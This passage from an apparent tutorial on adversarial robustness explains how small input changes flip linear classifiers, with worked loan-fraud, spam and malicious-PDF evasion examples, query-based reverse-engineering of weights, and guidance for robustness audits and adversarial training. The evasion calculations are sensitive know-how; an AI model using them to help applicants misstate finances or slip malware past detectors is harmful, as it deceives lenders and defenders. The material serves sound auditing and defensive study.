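- **L2 (the straight-line distance may be at most ε):** w·δ is the length of w times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is greatest when δ is parallel to w, and the total is then ε times the L2 norm of the weights.

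The norm of the weights that appears in each answer is called the dual norm, written ‖w‖\*. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define it for any norm as the largest value that |w·δ| can take when δ has a size of at most 1. A budget of ε can therefore move the score by ε‖w‖\* and no further. The score reaches zero when ε‖w‖\* equals its absolute value, so

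smallest flipping change = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

The classifier assigns class 1, a refusal, only when the score is above zero, so a refusal becomes an acceptance when the score falls to exactly zero. To turn an acceptance into a refusal, the change must push the score slightly above zero.

A decision with a high score can still be easy to reverse. Multiplying the intercept and every weight by ten raises a score of 0.9 to 9, but it also multiplies the dual norm of the weights by ten, so the smallest change that flips the decision stays the same.

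An auditor can also use the formula to calculate robust accuracy without simulating any attacks. A correct decision stays the same under every change within the budget if its margin is greater than ε‖w‖\*, so the auditor only has to count the test cases with margins above that value.

### The loan applicant

The refused applicant has a score of 0.9, and the weights are 0.8 for debt ratio, 1.2 for late payments, −0.6 for years employed and 0.4 for recent credit applications.

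| Limit on the change | Dual norm of the weights | Smallest flipping change | What the applicant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (L∞) | 0.8 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.0 | 0.30 | Years employed up by 0.30, everything else down by 0.30 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | √2.6 = 1.61 | 0.56 | Debt ratio −0.28, late payments −0.42, years employed +0.21, applications −0.14 |
| Total change (L1) | 1.2 | 0.75 | Late payments −0.75 |
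| Debt ratio only | 0.8 | 1.125 | Debt ratio −1.125 |

The last row uses only the weight of the feature the applicant can change. Real attackers face more complicated restrictions, but the formula still gives a lower limit on the change they need.

The 0.30 in the top row applies to all four features and adds up to 1.2, so it is not a smaller change than the 0.75 on late payments. The norms measure size differently, so their results aren't comparable.

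A change with an L2 size of 0.5, like the one tried in the first section, can move the score by at most 0.5 × 1.61, or about 0.81, which is too little to flip the decision. An L∞ budget of 0.4 would have been more than enough, because it allows the score to move by up to 0.4 × 3.0, or 1.2.

These figures are in standard deviations. If the standard deviation of late payments is two payments, then a change of 0.75 is one and a half payments, and the applicant has to remove two from the record because payments come in whole numbers. An honest applicant could use the same arithmetic to see what to improve.

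### Why the formula is only approximate for a neural network

The formula is exact for a linear classifier because the weights are the same for every input. In a neural network, the effect of a feature on the score changes from one input to the next. An attacker can measure the slope of the score at the current input and treat the network as linear from there, but the result may be wrong. Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its score is x² − 1. At x = 2, the score is 3 and the slope is 4, so the formula gives 0.75 as the smallest change that flips the decision. The score actually reaches zero at x = 1, a change of 1.

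Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this approximation into an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attacker calculates how the model's loss would respond to a small increase in each feature, then moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this is exactly the L∞ attack in the table above, so it raises the loss as much as the budget allows. For a neural network, it is only a good guess at the strongest attack, so if it fails, a better attack within the same budget might still succeed.

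Many neural networks are made of linear pieces that meet at edges. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every piece along a line between two inputs, and uses it to test how well the approximation holds. The original image and the attacked one lay on different pieces, and the network was significantly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack often succeeds anyway, but these findings are a reason not to treat the distance it finds as the smallest that flips the decision.

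### Many small changes

When a case has many features, tiny changes to each can add up. Suppose a classifier has 784 features with an average absolute weight of 0.1, and an attacker may change each feature by 0.01. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 784 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.78. If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. With weights of equal size, the score then typically moves by √784 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.03, which is 28 times less.

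A classifier can pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove that a linear classifier with d features tolerates random noise roughly proportional in size to √d times the average smallest change that flips its decision, with both measured in the L2 norm. If the noise may flip a decision at most 1 per cent of the time, the tolerated noise is at least 0.31√d times that average change, or 8.6 times for 784 features. They measured a ratio of about 12 for a linear support vector machine (SVM) that separated handwritten 4s from 5s.

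Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Each image, from the standard MNIST collection, has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives the 784 features used above. The error rate was 1.6 per cent on unchanged images and 99 per cent when the attack changed every pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the attack is exact for logistic regression, all but about 1 per cent of the digits must have had margins below 0.25 times the L1 norm of the weights.

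A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but the experiment still shows a serious failure. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the budget by arguing that each pixel essentially records either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

With the same budget, the error rate was 99.9 per cent for a linear classifier for all ten digits and 89.4 per cent for a neural network. This is weak evidence that the network was more robust, because the attack may not have found the most damaging changes to the network's inputs.

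### Linearity or a tilted boundary

Researchers disagree about why such small changes work. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the wrong answers lie in tiny pockets scattered among the right ones, like the rational numbers among the reals, and that the extreme non-linearity of neural networks might create these pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity instead. With n features and an average absolute weight of m, a budget of ε can move the score by up to εmn, which grows with n even though no single feature changes by more than ε. They conclude that a linear model can be vulnerable if it has enough features, and that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

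They had some evidence for the second claim. Attacks designed for linear models worked on networks. When they moved an image further in the attack direction, a network kept misclassifying it over a wide range, which would be unlikely if the errors lay in tiny pockets. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. Among attacked images that both a network and a linear classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

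Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of features. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the ratio between the attacker's effect and the score doesn't change. To test this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, added a little noise to both versions, and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Making each one misclassify 99 per cent of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so using 50 times as many pixels did not make the attack less visible.

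They also constructed a problem where no small change flips the decision. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly, so the attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey. A person would also place that image between the two classes.

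The effect of dimension depends on how informative the added features are. Suppose there are n independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and each class average is a distance a from the midpoint between the classes. The best weights are then all equal. A typical case, at its class average, lies a√n standard deviations from the boundary and flips when every feature moves by a toward the other class. If each feature is equally informative, adding more leaves the flipping change at a, which supports Tanay and Griffin. But 99.7 per cent accuracy requires a = 1.4 with 4 features and only a = 0.1 with 784. With many features, a classifier can be accurate even when each feature is almost useless on its own, and changing each one by a tenth of a standard deviation then flips a typical decision.

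Tanay and Griffin start their own explanation with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the closer average. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. Tanay and Griffin call the angle between this direction and another classifier's weight vector the deviation angle. If the boundary passes midway between the class averages, the L2 distance from each average to the boundary is half the distance between the averages times the cosine of the deviation angle. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the boundary comes very close to the data.

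The two-feature example shows how a classifier's decision boundary can tilt without losing accuracy. Suppose someone records the second feature, the suppressor, in units ten times as large, which divides its values by ten and makes its standard deviation 0.1. Linear discriminant analysis then gives it a weight ten times as large, and every decision stays the same.

| Classifier | Direction of the weights | Deviation angle | Distance from class average to boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (L2 budget of 0.1) |
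|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.50 | 69.1% | 65.5% |
| Both features | (1, −8) | 83° | 0.06 | 79.8% | 30.5% |

The second classifier is more accurate on unchanged cases but much easier to attack, because it relies on a feature that hardly varies. A change of 0.06 in that feature is small in absolute terms but more than half its standard deviation.

The tilt in this example at least improves clean accuracy, but Tanay and Griffin show that a boundary can also tilt for no benefit. In one of their calculations, the data has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the direction with little variation changes only 0.2 per cent of decisions but brings typical cases about six times closer to the boundary.

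A training method may produce this kind of tilt by fitting chance patterns in its data. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5 per cent of the black and white images with pure noise. An SVM with a suitable penalty on large weights did not fit the noise images and had a deviation angle of 3 degrees. Without the penalty, the SVM classified every training image correctly, including the noise, and the angle was 87 degrees. The changes that flipped its decisions were barely visible and looked like random noise, as they do for neural networks, even though the SVM was linear.

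The 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty, the deviation angle rose from 4 to 83 degrees. Accuracy on new digits was best at an intermediate penalty, so the largest tilts made the classifier less accurate and less robust.

However, the penalty stopped working when they first divided each pixel by its standard deviation, a common preparation. The error rate was only 1.2 per cent, but the angle was about 86 degrees. Pixels near the edge of an image are almost always blank, so dividing by their tiny standard deviations magnifies them greatly. An attacker could change the decision by altering pixels that weren't part of the digit. A lender that standardises its features runs the same risk with any feature that hardly varies, so it should convert its weights back to the original units before calculating how much an attacker would have to change.

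For linear classifiers, the tilting account explains more of the experimental results, including why the penalty matters so much, but it doesn't explain every case where a small change flips the decision. In the example with 784 independent features, the weights point straight from one class average to the other, so there is no tilt, but a tiny change to each feature is still enough to flip the decision.

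For neural networks, Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that a curved version of tilting is responsible. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* finds unusual non-linearity in the direction of attack, which weakens the linear explanation but doesn't establish tilting. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the tilting account by conjecturing that training a network on attacked images removes the tilt.

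### A limit on every linear classifier

Fawzi and colleagues offer a third explanation, which is that the classifier is not flexible enough for the task. They support it with a limit that applies to every linear classifier, however it was trained. For two equally common classes and an intercept of zero, the limit is

average flipping change (L2) ≤ ½‖μ1 − μ0‖ + 2MR

where μ1 and μ0 are the class averages, M is the greatest length that an input can have, and R is the error rate.

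The proof uses the flipping formula, which gives a case's distance from the boundary as its absolute score divided by ‖w‖. If the classifier makes no errors, each case's absolute score equals its margin, and the average margin is ½w·(μ1 − μ0). This average cannot exceed ½‖w‖ × ‖μ1 − μ0‖, and dividing by ‖w‖ gives the first term. A wrong decision has a negative margin, so counting its distance as positive requires a correction of at most 2M. Only a share R of the cases needs that correction, which gives the second term.

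If the class averages are close together, an accurate linear classifier must be easy to attack. A classifier can still be robust if it makes many errors. For example, one that refuses every applicant is perfectly robust, since no change to an application affects its decision.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with small images that each contain one vertical or horizontal line. The vertical images are slightly brighter. A person would tell the two kinds apart by the direction of the line, but a linear classifier can't, because the average vertical image and the average horizontal image differ only in brightness. The best linear classifier adds up the brightness and makes no errors. In a 2 × 2 version with a brightness shift of 0.05 per pixel, an L2 change of 0.1 reverses its decision. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the line, and reversing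 its decision takes a change of 0.71.

They also tested SVMs on real images, all scaled to a length of 1.

| | Handwritten 4s and 5s | Photos of aeroplanes and cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Linear SVM: test error | 7.0% | 21.3% |
| Linear SVM: average flipping change | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Most robust curved SVM: test error | 0.5% | 13.1% |
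| Most robust curved SVM: average flipping change | 0.32 | 0.06 |

On the digits, the curved boundary was four times as robust as the linear one and also more accurate, as the explanation predicts. On the photos, flexibility hardly helped, and one of the other curved SVMs was slightly less robust than the linear one. The figures for the curved SVMs may be too high, because they come from a search that can miss the smallest change.

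The limit is loose in practice. For the digits, its first term is 0.14. The linear SVM got 4.8 per cent of the training images wrong, which adds about 0.10, so the limit is 0.24, three times the measured 0.08. The limit is most useful before training, as a warning that no linear classifier will be both accurate and robust if the class averages nearly coincide.

### Whether the true class has changed too

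A classifier's decision can still be correct after a perturbation reverses it. If someone turns the right half of a black image white, the image now belongs to the other class, and the classifier should change its answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, call a perturbation consistent if it reverses the model's decision but leaves the score under the true rule unchanged, and inconsistent if the true score changes as well.

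When the true rule is also linear, with weights w★, a consistent perturbation must satisfy w★·δ = 0. Any part of the model's weights that is a multiple of w★ then has no effect, so the attacker can use only the rest. The smallest consistent change is

|score| / (smallest value of ‖w − νw★‖\* over all numbers ν)

If the model's weights are an exact multiple of the true ones, the denominator is zero and no consistent attack exists.

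Suppose that people default whenever their true score is above zero, and that this score is the lender's score with the weight on recent credit applications set to zero. The true weights are then (0.8, 1.2, −0.6, 0). The refused applicant has a true score of 0.8, so the refusal is correct. Each change in the table below lowers the lender's score to zero, so the lender grants the loan.

| Change | True score afterwards | Would the applicant still default? |
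|---|---|---|
| All four features by 0.30 (L∞) | 0.02 | Yes |
| Straight-line change of 0.56 (L2) | −0.04 | No |
| Late payments −0.75 (L1) | −0.10 | No |
| Recent applications −2.25 | 0.80 | Yes |

Only the change to recent applications is consistent. It exploits the lender's mistake, and at 2.25 standard deviations it is much larger than the others. It may be impossible, because it could require a negative number of applications. The L∞ change is inconsistent because it lowers the true score from 0.80 to 0.02. The applicant would still default, however, so the lender's new decision is wrong. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that their definition misses such cases, so it understates how often an attack can cause a real error.

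*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a simpler test that does cover some of them. If a case is closer to the model's boundary than to the true boundary, an attacker can cross the model's boundary without changing the true class. This applicant's L2 distance is 0.56 from the lender's boundary and 0.51 from the true one, so the test doesn't guarantee that such an attack exists. The smallest change that gets the loan approved also changes the applicant's true class.

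Consistent attacks become easier as the number of features grows. Vilucchio and colleagues prove this for normally distributed features with a linear true rule. In their model, an L2 change of about 1/√d of the input's length can flip half of the labels consistently. With 784 features, that is less than 4 per cent of the length. More training data brings the model's weights closer to the true ones and makes these attacks harder, but under their assumptions no method can recover the true weights exactly from a limited sample.

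The distinction between consistent and inconsistent changes works well for pictures, where the altered pixels are what the model has to classify. In lending, it applies only if the record is accurate. If the applicant hides the late payments, the true score stays at 0.8, and the lender has approved someone who will default.

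## Testing against attackers found in practice

The formula for the smallest change that flips a prediction assumes an attacker who can alter every feature equally easily in either direction, which few real attackers can do. A spammer can add any number of words to an email but has to keep the ones that sell the product, and a loan applicant can't edit a credit bureau's records. A robustness test should therefore start with a written description of what the attacker can change and how easily.

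### Describing the attacker

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker usually wants to get a bad case accepted, but reaching the boundary may not be enough. Biggio and colleagues note that a defender can move the cut-off slightly to catch a case that only just crossed the boundary. If the loan applicant gets the score down to exactly 0 and the lender starts refusing anyone above −0.1, the applicant is refused again. A careful attacker therefore pushes the score as low as the limits allow.

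An attacker may know the list of features, the type of classifier, the weights, some of the training data, and the classifier's outputs on test cases.

An attacker's capability covers which features they can change, in which direction, how far and at what cost. Suppose the lender's fraud team describes a dishonest applicant as follows, with changes measured in standard deviations and with effort and the risk of discovery converted to dollars.

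| Feature | Weight | Useful direction | Largest change | Cost per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 0.8 | Down | 1.0 | $200 |
| Late payments | 1.2 | Down | None (the bureau supplies them) | – |
| Years employed | −0.6 | Up | 1.0 | $100 |
| Recent credit applications | 0.4 | Down | 0.5 | $50 |

The refused applicant has to lower the score by 0.9. The cheapest way is to start with the feature that lowers it most per dollar.

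- Lowering recent applications by 0.5 removes 0.2 and costs $25.
- Raising years employed by 1.0 removes 0.6 and costs $100.
- Lowering the debt ratio by 0.125 removes the last 0.1 and costs $25.

The total is $150, so an applicant to whom the loan is worth less than that has no reason to cheat. Late payments have the largest weight, but the applicant can't change them. The table also shows that the three changes can lower the score by at most 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.6, however much the applicant spends, so they can't reverse a refusal with a score above 1.6.

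### Pixels, words and applications

Most robustness tests limit the attacker to a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a given size in a given norm. This suits images because pixel values share one scale and can go up or down, and an image looks much the same after a small change.

Norm balls are a poor fit for changes to words and file contents. A word is either in an email or not, so adding half a word is meaningless. A norm ball can also be too small. Pasting 50 ordinary words into an email takes a spammer almost no effort, but it is a change of 50 in the L1 norm. Norm balls also ignore dependencies between features. A loan applicant who overstates their income also lowers their debt ratio, but a norm ball lets the two change independently.

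*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) cites a criticism by Apruzzese and colleagues that much security research has borrowed unrealistic attackers from computer vision. Its own experiments have the same problem. One of the datasets describes web addresses by 48 features that take only two or three values, and the attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For a yes/no feature that is evenly split, this is a change of 0.15, which is impossible for a real web address because it either has the feature or lacks it.

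With a linear classifier, an auditor can often easily replace the norm ball with a more realistic limit on what the attacker can change. Suppose an attacker can add items to a file but not remove any, and each addition raises one count by one. Then only additions to features with negative weights lower the score, and the feature with the most negative weight lowers it fastest. If a malicious file has a score of 2.4 and that weight is −0.3, the attacker needs 2.4/0.3 = 8 additions to reach the boundary. An auditor can do this calculation for every malicious file in the test data.

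### Spam filters

Spammers were an early example of attackers who respond to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) reports that standard filters such as naive Bayes worked well at first, but spammers learned to fool them by inserting words typical of ordinary mail and by breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. When engineers changed the filters to detect these tricks, the spammers found new ones. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary drift in the data because the emails change in response to the filter.

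They model the contest as a game in which each change to an email has a cost and getting it through the filter has a value. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the email through, and sends it unaltered if that cost exceeds the value.

Suppose an email's score is 2.0 above the cut-off. Deleting "free" removes 2.5, as in the earlier naive Bayes example, but makes the advertisement worse, at a cost of 4. The spammer can also add three ordinary words that remove 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, each at a cost of 1. Together they remove 2.1 at a cost of 3, so the email gets through with "free" still in it. Repeatedly choosing the change that removes the most per unit of cost would instead add the first two words and then delete "free", for a total cost of 6. Because a word can't be partly added or deleted, finding the cheapest set of changes is hard in general when there are many words.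 Dalvi and colleagues approximate the exact answer as closely as they like by rounding the scores.

Their spammer knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call that assumption unrealistic and ask how much an attacker can learn by experiment. They also give each feature its own cost per unit of change, as in the loan table above. *Adversarial Learning* presents efficient methods for reverse-engineering linear classifiers with continuous or yes/no features and demonstrates them on real spam data, which suggests that keeping such a classifier secret offers limited protection.

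An auditor can work out the relative weights in the loan rule by submitting test applications and learning only whether the lender grants or refuses each one. Starting from the refused applicant, the auditor changes one feature at a time until the decision flips. This takes a change of 1.125 standard deviations for debt ratio, 0.75 for late payments, 1.5 for years employed and 2.25 for recent applications. Dividing the score of 0.9 by these changes gives weights of size 0.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. An auditor who didn't know the score would still learn the ratios between the weights, which are enough to work out which changes reverse a decision. If each flip lies within a range of four standard deviations, halving the range ten times locates it to within 0.004, so all four features require about 40 test applications.

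### Malicious PDF files

Biggio and colleagues measured how quickly detection fails. They collected 500 malicious PDF files and 500 ordinary ones, and represented each file by its counts of about 100 structural keywords. They randomly split the files into training and test halves five times, and set each classifier's cut-off to flag 0.5 per cent of ordinary files.

The researchers let their attacker only increase the counts, because removing content from a PDF can break it, while adding content is easy. The researchers altered the counts rather than the files, reasoning that a matching file would be straightforward to make.

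The attacker almost always evaded the linear SVM with only 5 to 10 added keywords, regardless of how strongly large weights were penalized. Because a linear classifier's weights are the same for every file, the best attack was always to add the most helpful keyword until its count reached the cap of 100, then move on to the next. The most helpful keyword was the same for most files.

Hiding the weights gave little protection. In a second test, the attacker knew only the classifier's type and which features it used. The attacker collected 100 other files, recorded how the classifier labelled them, and trained a substitute on those labels. Attacks designed against the substitute worked only slightly less often on the original. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), also found that attackers could evade SVMs reliably with a substitute.

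Biggio and colleagues also attacked more complex classifiers. A curved SVM was more secure than the linear one, though it failed in a similar way. A neural network seemed much more robust than either, but partly because the attack stopped after a few steps. The attack followed the slope of the score downhill, and the network's score was almost flat for most malicious files. Adding a term that drew each file towards the ordinary ones gave the attack a direction to follow, and it succeeded far more often against the network. The same term made the attack on the linear SVM less effective, because it led away from the shortest route.

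*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists deep neural networks, SVMs, logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods among the models that evasion attacks easily fool.

### Borrowers who misstate their finances

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) limited their attacker to features that a borrower could plausibly misstate. They used about 396,000 loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. The main attacks changed four numbers: income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on revolving credit such as cards, and the share of that credit in use. They changed only the data of borrowers who had defaulted, to push them towards approval.

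The researchers compared logistic regression with a neural network and a transformer, a more elaborate network adapted from language models. They then repeated the study on loans from Prosper, a similar platform. The fast gradient attack in the table could shift each number by up to a tenth of its range. DeepFool searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, with no limit on the size of the change. The random corruption set some values to their minimum or maximum and swapped some categories.

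| | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lending Club**, AUC on unchanged loans | 0.904 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| AUC after fast gradient attack | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.868 |
| AUC after DeepFool | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| AUC after random corruption | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| Defaulters caught, unchanged loans | 75.8% | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Defaulters caught after fast gradient attack | 65.0% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
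| **Prosper**, AUC on unchanged loans | 0.702 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| AUC after fast gradient attack | 0.666 | 0.588 | 0.643 |
| AUC after DeepFool | 0.635 | 0.545 | 0.638 |

On Lending Club, the fast gradient attack lowered the AUC of logistic regression by 0.042, slightly more than that of the transformer (0.037) or the neural network (0.028). On Prosper the order was reversed, with drops of 0.036 for logistic regression, 0.068 for the transformer and 0.110 for the neural network. The Prosper test sets were much smaller, at about 3,900 loans each, but the neural network's drop was several times the variation between them.

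The figures for the three models are not fully comparable. The single-step gradient attack is exact for a linear classifier but not for the other two models, so a 40-step version gave identical results for logistic regression. DeepFool is meant to move inputs across the decision boundary, but the neural network still caught 75 per cent of Lending Club defaulters after the attack, which probably means it failed in many cases. A second set of cross-validation results in the same paper gives 64 per cent, which is another reason not to rank the models by their DeepFool results.

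The size of the allowed change is also questionable. Incomes in the raw data went up to $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range is about $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, so the actual allowance depends on the cutoff they used. The attack also changed income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although a lender could check one against the other. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks only approximate real fraud and don't fully reflect what is feasible, what borrowers have an incentive to do, or what lenders verify.

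Adding attacked loans to the training data raised the AUC under the same attack above its value on unchanged loans, to 0.947 for logistic regression and 0.980 for the transformer. These scores make the defence look much better than it is, because the attack shifted only the defaulters, and by a fixed amount. The models learned to treat that shift as a sign of default, but real borrowers who lie are unlikely to all lie by the same amount.

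### Twenty-seven small datasets

Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, testing six classifiers on 27 datasets, including medical records, types of glass and wine quality. Their attacker had no fixed budget, but it could move a case only within a region defined by the most similar training cases, so the altered case still resembled real ones. The tight version of the attack used one neighbouring case to define this region, and the loose version used three.

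| Classifier | Unchanged cases | Tight attack | Loose attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 74.2% | 68.4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 83.4% | 69.1% | 63.3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 83.5% | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Single decision tree | 78.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 75.7% | 43.6% |
| Howso | 81.9% | 73.7% | 59.6% |

XGBoost was 3.9 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on unchanged cases and 5.1 points less accurate under either attack. The nearest-neighbour method, which copies the labels of the most similar training cases, had the highest accuracy under the tight attack and by far the lowest under the loose one.

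Hazard and colleagues work for the company that makes Howso, so they were testing their own product. This matters less for the comparison between logistic regression and XGBoost, since neither is theirs and Howso did worse than logistic regression under both attacks. The small test sets are a greater concern. They had 12 to 360 cases, and with 12 cases a single error changes the accuracy by 8 points. The attack also did not always find the most damaging change. On one dataset, Howso's accuracy rose from 66.1 to 67.7 per cent under the tight attack, but a true worst-case attack could never raise accuracy, because it could always leave a case unchanged. Some losses were also much larger than the averages. Logistic regression typically lost 7 points under the loose attack, but it lost 46 on one dataset.

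These accuracies assume that someone attacks every case. If only a share s of cases are attacked, and those cases are otherwise typical, logistic regression has an accuracy of 79.5 − 11.1s under the loose attack and XGBoost has 83.4 − 20.1s. The two are equal when s = 3.9/9.0, or about 43 per cent, and the tight attack gives the same figure. Below that share, XGBoost makes fewer errors overall, even though it is easier to attack. A lender with a few dishonest applicants is probably well below that threshold. Malware is different because nearly every malicious file may come from someone trying to evade detection.

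### Whether linear classifiers are easier to attack

No single ranking of classifiers fits all these results. Linear classifiers do badly against an attacker who can easily make large changes to a few features. The PDF attacker needed only one or two keywords, and they worked on almost every file. A curved classifier can limit this, because the effect of a keyword may shrink as its count rises or depend on what else the file contains. A curved boundary also did better on the handwritten digits in the previous section.

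Logistic regression did better than boosted trees when altered cases had to stay close to real ones. One plausible reason is that trees divide the data at sharp cut-offs. If a tree refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 0.49, an applicant at 0.50 can reverse the decision by lowering the ratio by 0.01, whereas the same change moves a linear classifier's score only slightly. This evidence comes from one study of small datasets. In the credit study, the models performed about equally well under random corruption, the mildest kind of test.

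The ranking may also change if the developer trains the models on adversarial examples. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) argues that this training can make neural networks more secure than other models, but that linear models gain much less from it.

Reports that a complex model is robust need more checking than reports that a linear one is. For example, Rajhans and Khawarev tested XGBoost on the web address data, scoring robustness as average accuracy over attack budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. XGBoost scored 0.98 against an attack called ZOO, almost the same as its accuracy on unchanged cases, but 0.36 against another called Square Attack.

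ZOO estimates the slope of the model's output by making tiny changes to the input. A tree model's output is constant between cut-offs, so the estimated slope is nearly always zero and the attack moves at random. Square Attack doesn't need the slope because it tries random changes and keeps those that worsen the model's output. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change ZOO's result against XGBoost. Testing with ZOO alone would therefore have made XGBoost look nearly unbreakable. The study did not test a linear classifier, so its results don't show whether XGBoost is better or worse than one.

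A linear classifier can't produce this kind of false reassurance if the auditor calculates the worst change to the input directly. If a linear baseline is 68 per cent accurate under attack and a complex model is 72 per cent accurate, the auditor can conclude that the complex model holds up better only if the attack on it was close to the strongest possible.

### What a robustness test should record

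A second auditor should be able to repeat the test and compare another model with it. This requires at least the following:

- **The attacker:** the features they can change, the direction, limit and cost of each change, and what they know about the model. If they use a substitute, the record should give the number of cases used to train it.
- **Who is attacked:** which class the test alters, and what share of cases. The gradient attacks and DeepFool in the credit study altered only defaulters, so those results should not be compared directly with the results of a test that altered everyone, such as the study's own random corruption.
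- **Results at several budgets, starting from zero:** two models can have the same accuracy at one budget and very different accuracy at half of it.
- **Errors of each kind:** for malware, the share of malicious files caught at a fixed rate of false alarms, and for a lender, the share of defaulters caught. Overall accuracy can hide a large fall in either if bad cases are rare.
- **The cost of reversing decisions:** for a linear classifier, the auditor can calculate the cheapest successful attack on each case. "One refusal in eight could be reversed for under $150" tells a lender more than a distance in standard deviations.
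- **The attack's settings:** the method, number of steps, step size and number of queries. Rajhans and Khawarev found that a ten-step attack on a neural network did less damage than a single-step one, and traced this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by only 0.1, a third of their largest budget.
- **Results from a second attack that works differently:** this is essential for complex models. For a linear one, the exact calculation is enough if it covers all the attacker's limits.
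- **Uncertainty:** the number of test cases and the variation between repeated runs. With 62 cases and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the 95 per cent interval extends about 11 points either way.

The auditor should also look for results that a sound test can't produce. If the attacker can leave a case unchanged, accuracy should never rise under attack or as the budget grows. An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as a single-step attack. If any of these checks fails, the auditor should repair the attack before drawing conclusions about the model.

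## Training for robustness and what it costs

If a robustness test finds too many reversible decisions, a lender can refit the classifier to make them harder to reverse. The usual method is adversarial training, which treats every training case as though an attacker had already made the most damaging change to it. The refitted classifier makes more mistakes on unaltered cases, and training it often takes more data.

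### The robust objective

Fitting a classifier normally means choosing the weights that minimise the average of h(margin) over the training cases, where h is a loss such as the logistic or hinge loss. An attacker with a budget of ε can lower a case's margin by ε‖w‖\* and no further, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. Neither loss ever falls as the margin shrinks, so the worst possible loss for a case is the loss at the lowered margin. The robust objective is therefore the average of

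h(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖\*)

where y is the true label, +1 or −1. If the refused loan applicant would really have defaulted, their margin is 0.9 and their logistic loss is 0.34. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.1 × 3.0, to 0.6, and the loss rises to 0.44.

The objective is still convex, so if no small adjustment to the weights improves it, no large one will either. With a neural network, a large adjustment might still help. The objective is convex because it is the largest average loss over all the allowed changes to the training cases. For any fixed set of changes, the average is an ordinary logistic or hinge loss on altered data, which is convex, and the largest of any set of convex functions is also convex.

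Goodfellow and colleagues gave this objective for logistic regression in 2014, but their printed formula has a slip. With ζ(z) standing for ln(1 + e^z), they wrote the loss as

ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b))

which multiplies the penalty by the label. For class 1 this is correct. For the other class the penalty changes sign, so the attack appears to help the classifier. Suppose the applicant would have repaid, so that the refusal is a mistake. The loss is 1.24 without an attack, and the printed formula lowers it to 1.04 when the attacker has a budget of 0.1. The correct form is

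ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

which raises it to 1.46. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, use the correct form.

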